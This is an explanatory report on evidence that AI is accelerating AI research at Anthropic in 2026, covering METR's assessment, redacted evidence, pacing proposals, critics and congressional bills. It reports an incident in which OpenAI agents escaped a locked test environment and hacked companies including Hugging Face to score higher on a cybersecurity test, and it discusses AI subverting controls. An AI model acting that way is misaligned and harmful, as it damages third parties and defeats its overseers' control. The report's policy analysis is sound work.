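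This threshold matters because every other safety margin depends on an assumed rate of progress. The planned response is fairly mild, however, and does not limit how fast Anthropic develops AI. The company plans to record critical development activity and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. It also plans security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and better internal tests of its safeguards against misuse. The policy includes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them alone.

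Anthropic can also rewrite the policy, and it brought three new versions into effect between late April and early July 2026.

### From the February report to the investors' prospectus

In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May METR criticised the argument as inadequately supported. Anthropic had drawn on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

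METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because later tests had shown that Opus 4.6 could not do the work. The more important criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before it could do all of it.

By August that possibility was the main issue. In the public version of that month's risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, contrasts this with the private version, which METR had read and in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two.

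METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because a reader who knows only that the factor is below two could just as easily imagine 1.2. Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 amounts to about eleven days of progress at the old rate, far less than the uncertainty in the estimate.

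In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public. Its S-1, the document in which a company tells investors about its business and risks, went through three versions in 15 days. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might fail to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it admitted that this had occurred before, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

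On 10 November Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall pace of progress, not on observations of current models. It also removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. One day earlier, in a report on its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns only that model, while the later one concerns the direction of the whole research programme.

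A threshold gives more lead time when a company's expectations are enough to meet it. Benchmark scores show how fast research was going while a model was in development, so a company that waits for them will act late. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that much of its evidence comes from such lagging indicators. However, outsiders can in principle check an observation, but to check a forecast they need to know what it predicts, and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

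The choice of audience is also odd. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public learned of the determination from a warning to prospective shareholders. That document presents the acceleration as both a hazard and a selling point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the original filing as saying that recursive self-improvement is the core business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Investors may therefore welcome the determination, even though it ought to worry regulators.

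### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out its assessment between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's access was broad, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

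METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It based the published part of this estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had shown a jump for Mythos Preview in April. The last column of the table converts each figure into the unit used for earlier discontinuities, assuming the new pace lasts one year.

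| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate | Lead over the old trend after a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, possibly near 1.3 or 3 | 12 months (4 to 24) |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times | 11 months |
| 95% interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 6 to 22 months |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 1 to 23 months |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times | 5 months |

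The range across methods is wider than the statistical interval, mainly at the lower end. A briefing that gave only "1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8" would make the result look more certain than it is.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of its apparent acceleration isn't real. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 is the less reliable number. The difference between five months and eleven is considerable for a regulator concerned with the whole industry.

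Unreleased models made the acceleration easier to see. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, a sceptic could argue that Mythos was a single step and that the rate of progress had not changed. Someone outside the company could not have known that the internal models lie further along a steeper line, or that including the latest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

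METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed more in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That is less than a doubling, but Anthropic's policy only requires AI to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of one.

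METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". It saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. But it also cautioned that the earlier rate may have been unusually slow, that Anthropic's benchmarks are running out of difficult questions, and that nobody knows how closely progress on well-specified tasks matches progress on messier work.

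### Could something else explain the doubling?

The acceleration may have an explanation other than AI assistance. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to METR's assessment by comparing companies. The industry's pace nearly doubled in 2024 with reinforcement learning, but almost all of that increase came from OpenAI. Anthropic's pace did not double until late 2025. Each company has therefore had one doubling, and few people credited OpenAI's to AI coding agents, which were still poor at the time. Anthropic may have received the same benefit a year later.

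This explanation would also account for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Figures for the whole industry already include OpenAI's earlier acceleration, so the baseline is higher and the new pace stands out less.

METR's account is partly compatible with this, since METR thinks other factors mattered more at first and AI is sustaining the pace now. An acceleration from reinforcement learning should fade once reinforcement learning takes up most of a company's computing power, while one from AI systems doing research should persist or grow as the models improve. Another year of scores would help distinguish the two explanations, but a regulator who waits that long loses most of the benefit of an early threshold.

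A second alternative combines a jump with a smaller change of pace. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by another LessWrong user, redraws METR's graph with a step up at Mythos followed by a new trend. The new slope is about 1.6 or 1.7 times the old one, and the line fits the data quite well. dprkay suspects that the pace was closer to 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently. Hiring may also have contributed. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest.

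### From a doubled pace to tenfold faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues in four steps that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' own work much more, perhaps tenfold.

The first step separates software from hardware. Of the two parts of effective compute, training compute and algorithms, researchers directly improve only the algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must provide all the extra progress. Let *s* be the speed-up in overall progress and *k* the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms. Then

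speed-up in algorithms = 1 + (*s* − 1) ÷ *k*

Doubling the overall pace of progress requires algorithms to improve three times as fast if they used to provide half the progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they provided two thirds. Cotra arrives at a factor of about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step separates researchers' labour from the computing power used to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that both matter equally, using a standard economic formula in which the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental computing power. If computing power stays on its old path, labour must speed up by the square of the figure from the first step, which gives a range of 4 to 9.

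The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Hiring and additional computers previously offset this difficulty and kept progress steady. When progress doubles, researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, and AI has to help more each month to maintain the new pace. To account for several months of acceleration, Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, but calls it very uncertain.

Finally, Cotra compares the result with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. A tenfold speed-up is as if each researcher lived through ten working days for every day that passed outside. This is much more than giving each researcher a team of ten, because no time is lost coordinating colleagues.

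The assumption of equal weights is the weakest of these, because a small change in the weights has a large effect on the required speed-up. If *w* is the weight of labour, the required speed-up is the figure for algorithms raised to the power 1 ÷ *w*. The table does not include the third step.

| Weight of researchers' labour | Algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast | Algorithms improve 3 times as fast |
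|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 4-fold | 5-fold |
| One half (Cotra) | 6-fold | 9-fold |
| One third | 16-fold | 27-fold |

Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power provides about two thirds of the input to AI research, which corresponds to the last row. Researchers would then need to work 16 to 27 times as fast, which is more than even Anthropic's staff have reported. Either computing power matters less than Ho and Whitfill think, or AI has caused much less than a doubling.

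The starting point is also uncertain. If the industry-wide factor of 1.4 is more accurate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, AI has raised the pace by 32%. With equal weights throughout and before the third adjustment, labour would then need to speed up by a factor of only 2.7.

The agreement with staff reports is weaker support than it looks, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) notes that participants in its early 2025 study overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points, and that surveys tend to show larger gains than field experiments. Kwa (2026), also at METR, used a more objective measure, the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the code was of similar quality and no wordier, Kwa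 inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, although some colleagues disagreed.

Cotra's formula shows how much the difference between "more than two" and ten matters. With equal weights and no adjustment for harder ideas, doubling the speed of labour would raise the overall pace by only about 20%, and quadrupling it would raise the pace by 50%. Carefully measuring how much faster Anthropic's researchers work would therefore also test METR's claim that AI is the main cause of the acceleration. If they worked four times as fast, AI could explain about half of a doubling in the overall pace.

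Cotra then argues that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson is more cautious about this step. A doubled pace without faster growth in computing power is evidence against the view that a shortage of computers prevents any speed-up. But a shortage could still slow progress later, and researchers may be able to discover some algorithms only by training ever larger models. Davidson's inference also assumes that AI labour caused the doubling, so nostalgebraist's objection applies to it too. Even if the feedback loop is too weak to keep accelerating progress, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

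### Relying on evidence that nobody can see

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

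Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help other companies develop AI faster. This concern is serious because rivals could speed up if they learned which methods had worked or which expected obstacles had turned out to be minor, and publishing the assessment would then add to the danger it measures. But a company protecting its commercial lead could give the same reason, and an outsider cannot tell which redactions serve which purpose. A bare estimate of AI's contribution, which METR did publish, would probably be much less useful to a rival than a description of a training method.

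Publishing everything might not have settled the matter. METR describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. In one quotation that dprkay noticed, an Anthropic researcher's favoured interpretation appears only as "redacted non-AI factor", so readers cannot judge how good that explanation was.

Outsiders who cannot see the evidence can still consider how far to trust METR. It had criticised Anthropic's February report and corrected its August one, which suggests that it is independent of the company. Mowshowitz adds that the finding went against the expectations of METR's team, which had not anticipated a substantial acceleration. However, METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. One team member also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined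 an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

They can also ask whether their decision depends on the missing evidence. In the earlier example, a dangerous capability is 36 months away on the old trend and the safeguard takes 18 months. The capability arrives in about 28 months at 1.3 times the old pace, 18 months at twice the pace, and 12 months at three times. A regulator who starts now has about ten months to spare in the first case, none in the second, and is six months late in the third. Waiting makes all three worse, so the regulator can begin work on the safeguard without seeing the redacted material. A decision to restrict training depends more on that material, because a restriction could impose large costs at 1.3 times the old pace and be urgently necessary at three times. Anyone making that decision needs to know why METR favours a figure near two.

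### Indicators, evaluators and subpoenas

The least intrusive remedy is for companies to measure the same things in the same way. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more than a dozen indicators. Some help track how far automation has gone, including the number of researchers, how they divide their time, and the share of the research budget spent on computers instead of people. Randomised trials could compare how people work with and without AI, which would provide the measurement missing from Cotra's calculation.

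Other indicators measure how well people can understand and control AI research. Automated researchers produce more code and decisions to review, while a company may employ fewer people who know the systems well enough to find mistakes. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore want companies to track how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, what AI systems have permission to do, how often they subvert instructions or controls, and how many errors escape review. None of these measures is reliable alone, but a rise in both high-stakes use and undetected errors would be alarming at any rate of progress.

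Companies could report some indicators confidentially to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry, to keep useful information from rivals. Totals protect secrets less well when there are only a few leading companies. If three report, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the combined figure for the other two. Reporting separately and confidentially to the regulator avoids this problem, provided the regulator can keep the reports secure.

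One proposed indicator is how a company divides its computing power among different kinds of work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. A reporting requirement would prevent a company from dropping such a check.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for long periods, can examine matters that no standard form anticipates. Through its access, METR found that the figure described as "less than two" was 1.97, and it gave the public its first view of progress in unreleased models. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will host such evaluators even if other companies do not, but will accept limits on the pace of development only if they apply to the whole industry. The company still decides what the evaluators may see and publish, which weakens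 the arrangement. Legislation could give them a right to particular data and let an independent official rule on disputed redactions.

The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would not require the company's agreement. Mowshowitz supports the proposal and wants legislators to see the full METR report and whatever else the company knows. A subpoena could work before any new reporting law took effect. But if Anthropic's worry about rivals is sound, the committee would have to read the most sensitive parts in private, and the public would again receive a conclusion without its evidence. A subpoena would also cover only one company at one point in time. If progress were twice as fast as before, a committee that took six months to obtain and study the documents would miss what used to be a year's worth of progress.

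## AI developers' calls for a slower pace in 2026

Anthropic disclosed its threshold decision in a prospectus, but it addressed legislators more directly in three essays on AI policy that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published between June and November 2026. Each essay asked for stronger rules than the last. Employees of several frontier developers and the heads of two rival companies also called for a slower pace. These insiders may be the first to notice a jump, but they also have a financial interest in being believed.

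### Five warnings in six months

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), a June essay mainly about US policy, Amodei explained why earlier warnings had persuaded so few people. AI companies were looking at a trend and strongly suspected that AI would soon reshape policy as thoroughly as nuclear weapons had, while policymakers were looking at what AI could do at the time, which seemed about as important as a new consumer app. Amodei conceded that the policymakers had a point, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and a law written in 2023 might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic had therefore asked for measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports.

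Amodei thought Mythos Preview had changed this, because its hacking ability proved "beyond doubt" that AI models were now tools of strategic importance. He asked Congress for rules like those for aircraft, with compulsory testing and a power to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. The demonstration was easier to grasp than a trend line, but it showed only that AI could already hack. A reader still had to trust the trend to expect much more within a year or two.

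A second demonstration came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said that OpenAI had paused its model training, and later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

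One week after the disclosure, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei and staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day.

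The signatories argued from incentives rather than measurements. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone together. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. This probably helps explain why so many could sign, since even someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely can want the means to slow down to be in place.

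On 12 September, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers had to improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown a swarm of agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried, without giving a probability, that within six to 12 months (March to September 2027) a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

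He also explained why he now wanted a slower pace, which he had thought made little sense in 2023, when other technology leaders called for a six-month pause. He argued that extra time is valuable only if researchers can use it. The models of 2023 could not deceive people or act on their own in any coherent way, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

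The September plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition between them made agreement legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Altman and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, both responded favourably. Neither response committed a company to a particular speed.

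On 17 October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave the Per Jacobsson lecture to economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. In the speech, reproduced in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he declared that "the singularity is here", by which he meant a period in which AI accelerates science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. As evidence, he cited AI solutions to famous mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and a nearly tenfold increase in the code Anthropic's researchers produce.

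Clark asked his listeners to expect and prepare for rapid change. He focused on how countries could share the benefits and left most of the dangers to later issues of his newsletter. His request was too general for a finance ministry to do much with, and he gave no date by which the effects should be obvious.

### The November proposals

On 30 November Amodei turned the request for a slower pace into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles:

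1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks each time they began to train it or use it internally, and would publish serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A legal "speed limit" would prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement.
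5. The government could hold back models that reached certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

The government's power to block a model would cover internal training and use, where an intelligence explosion could begin, as well as public release.

Under the speed limit, a company that finishes a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei prefers this to a ban on recursive self-improvement because the term covers a wide range of activities. For years, AI has written code for filtering training data, which hardly anyone considers dangerous. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor without any human understanding the result. Amodei thinks this may be possible soon and that no company should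 allow it.

Anthropic adopted a shorter version on its own, which it calls an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reports that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its models from theft and to improve alignment. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

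### How much time a wait would buy

A company can keep working with its older models during the wait, so it loses only the extra speed that the new one would have provided. If research goes *g* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, then

delay = length of wait × (1 − 1 ÷ *g*)

| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
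| 1.5 times as fast | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 3 times as fast | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |

The wait is therefore a small burden on a company when progress is gradual and a much larger one after a jump, which is useful in a rule meant for sudden acceleration. But the rule depends on someone deciding which models are "significantly" more capable. A company that improved its model in many small steps might never trigger the wait.

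The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, used its own forecasting model to estimate the delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the median estimate is that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout takeoff, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, and the uncertainty is large.

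The six-week training delay set Anthropic's research back by an estimated two or three days, because its other research continued. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimate is compatible with Amodei's description of the delay as substantial, since a product that ships six weeks late can lose customers even if the research behind it hardly slows.

The legal wait is too short by Amodei's standard. In September he hoped for an extra year or two, but estimates of the time gained from a 60-to-90-day wait are under half a year. The agency could extend the wait, and its power to block models might add more time, but both would depend on officials making difficult decisions quickly. The wait would also give evaluators time to examine a model before its developer uses it for research. METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, which would fit within a 90-day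 wait but not one of 60 or 14 days.

### Critics who want a much longer delay

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, had compared Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 instead of stopping. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he changed the slower speed to 85. If six more generations of models lead to an AI that nobody can stop, waiting 14 days each time delays that AI by 84 days. Even this overestimates the delay, because it assumes that research stops during each wait.

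Häggström's main objection is moral. Amodei wants the longer wait but will not adopt it without a guarantee that competitors will do the same. Häggström replies that people on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever their rivals do. Amodei would not accept that he is on that course, since he thinks careful developers can make the risks "very small". He also believes that a careful company in the lead can induce others to copy its safety practices, and that it would do this less effectively if it fell behind. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), answers that a company racing to set a good example also induces its rivals to race.

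Lifland supports embedded evaluators, compulsory testing and the power to block models, and considers the waiting period promising. He disagrees about the size of the problem because he thinks researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe, so the slowdown has to last many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. He would also cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, which an inspector could check without judging how dangerous a model is.

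The choice between these positions depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Anyone who gives even a moderate probability to Amodei's account of an internet-wide attack within a year should find 14 days hard to defend. But if the acceleration comes mostly from reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suggested, a reader could consider a few months' wait ample.

### Regulatory capture

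David Sacks, who had declared the "Doomer narratives" wrong after GPT-5, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules to serve itself, for example by making them too expensive for smaller competitors. In September, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported his earlier response that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down.

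Sacks and Häggström want opposite policies, but both ask why a company that believes its own warning does not do more by itself. The July signatories' point about competitive pressure is a sound answer for a long pause, but a weaker one for a short pause, because Anthropic postponed training by six weeks without any law requiring it.

Critics on the left accepted the need for regulation but objected to the companies' role in writing it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called President Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, compared embedded evaluators with the bank supervisors Amodei had cited as a precedent. He wrote that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators invited by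 a company lack that backing.

The critics' best evidence was a draft bill that Anthropic had been privately circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the main bill before the House and argued that it could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law.

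Six weeks later Amodei went further, asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed in most areas and opposing any weakening of companies' liability for harm. The criticism may have changed the company's position, or the draft may have been an opening offer to Republicans. In either case, legislators should compare a company's drafts with its public essays, because the drafts show what the company would settle for.

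The charge of regulatory capture fits poorly where requirements increase with a developer's size, as they do in a House bill that Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes. A waiting period could favour the leading company or its rivals, depending on how it is drafted. If every company must wait after each of its own advances, their ranking stays roughly the same, which favours the leader. If only models that surpass all others trigger the wait, it holds back the leader and lets the rest catch up.

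### What a financial interest does to a warning

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published the September essay, and according to Karpf it was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf remarked that Amodei was very concerned about the race, but not enough to delay the sale. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had expressed a similar doubt in June, when Anthropic raised the idea of a global mechanism for slowing AI. He told Scientific American that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down".

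A listener can allow for this by asking how likely the speaker would be to give the same warning if it were false. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 10% chance of a dangerous acceleration. A disinterested expert would warn of it with 80% probability if it were real and 10% if it were not, so the expert's warning should raise the listener's estimate to about 47%. A company that gains from sounding powerful might warn with 80% probability if the danger were real and 60% if it were not, so its warning should raise the estimate only to about 13%. The company's interest makes its warning weaker evidence of the danger, but does not make it evidence against the danger.

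Some of a company's public statements deserve more skepticism than others. OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to invent a story in which its own agents broke into other companies, and METR investigated the incident separately. Altman's reaction also counts for more than Amodei's, because Altman had been a leading advocate of faster development. Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small" warrants more caution, since Anthropic's whole business depends on it.

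Costly actions are better evidence than essays that a company believes its own warning, because a company with doubts would be reluctant to pay for them. Investors did not seem to think Anthropic's commitments would be costly. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the November essay, though the price could have moved for other reasons. Even so, a 60-day wait that Anthropic adopted on its own would have been a more convincing signal than a 14-day one.

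A financial interest also affects the remedy a speaker proposes more than how the speaker describes the danger. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* separates the two, calling Anthropic "absolutely right" to warn about AI that improves itself but arguing that the company understates both the risks and the barriers to controlling the technology. An official can take such a warning as a reason to gather independent evidence, then get advice on the remedy from people with no financial interest in it.

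Weinberg notes in *AI's 'Pacing' Obsession Misses Real Political Problem* that Amodei tends to publish his most important messages as essays on his own website. An essay preserves caveats that a headline would drop, but it makes Amodei harder to question, because readers can't interrupt him to ask for a probability.

### The fear of losing to China

Amodei gives China as a reason not to stop. He writes that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He wants to protect that lead with stricter controls on chips and supports three bills for that purpose.

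*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) argued that a US slowdown would slow China too. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and could also steal American models and algorithms, so weaker American models would give them less to copy.

This reply works for a short delay. If the leading American company is nine months ahead and a legal wait delays it by four, it keeps a five-month lead even if China does not slow down at all, and a longer one if China depends on copying. But a slowdown of many years would use up any plausible lead, which is why Lifland considers an international agreement necessary. Amodei put such an agreement third in his September plan and said little about it in November. His proposals therefore fit his belief that a modest slowdown is enough, and they would need a different basis if that belief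 is wrong.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for frontier AI, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

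| Proposal | Standards and approval | Who examines the models | Limits on the growth of capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | None directly |
| MONITOR Act | Approval required before release | Independent organisations | None directly |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Models must meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside companies | Regulator may limit the rate of growth or the inputs to development |

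Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with sudden growth in capability. Its regulator could make companies set limits on how fast their models improve and keep to them. The regulator could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Its power to limit inputs might support the kind of cap on computing power that Lifland wants.

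Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the limits on growth would start in July 2028, ten months after the period in which Amodei feared an internet-wide attack might happen. If AI advanced at twice its old pace, those 18 months would bring three years' worth of progress. The Commerce Secretary's power to order an emergency halt would cover part of the gap, since it would be available almost immediately. But officials would need to know when to use it, and if the embedded evaluators are among the delayed measures, officials would have to rely on what companies chose to tell them.

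Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force set a much earlier deadline, giving frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### How far the warnings explain the bills

The FRONTIER Act began before most of the warnings. On 4 June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the draft it came from. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reported that its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, five days before the employees' letter. A Senate safety bill was also gaining support two days before Amodei's September essay (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

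Lawmakers were more specific about incidents than about forecasts. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, wanted to add rules on containing AI models to the bill because of the Hugging Face attack. On 16 September, a coalition of advocacy groups including ARI wrote to the Senate, citing the summer's incidents and whistleblowers. The coalition argued that the companies' conduct was a reason not to let them set the standards (ARI, 2026).

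The September essay probably added urgency. Three days after it appeared, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described two senators from opposite parties pressing for a vote on their bill. But the urgency did not produce a timetable, and that same day *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that some senators expected none of the pending bills to move.

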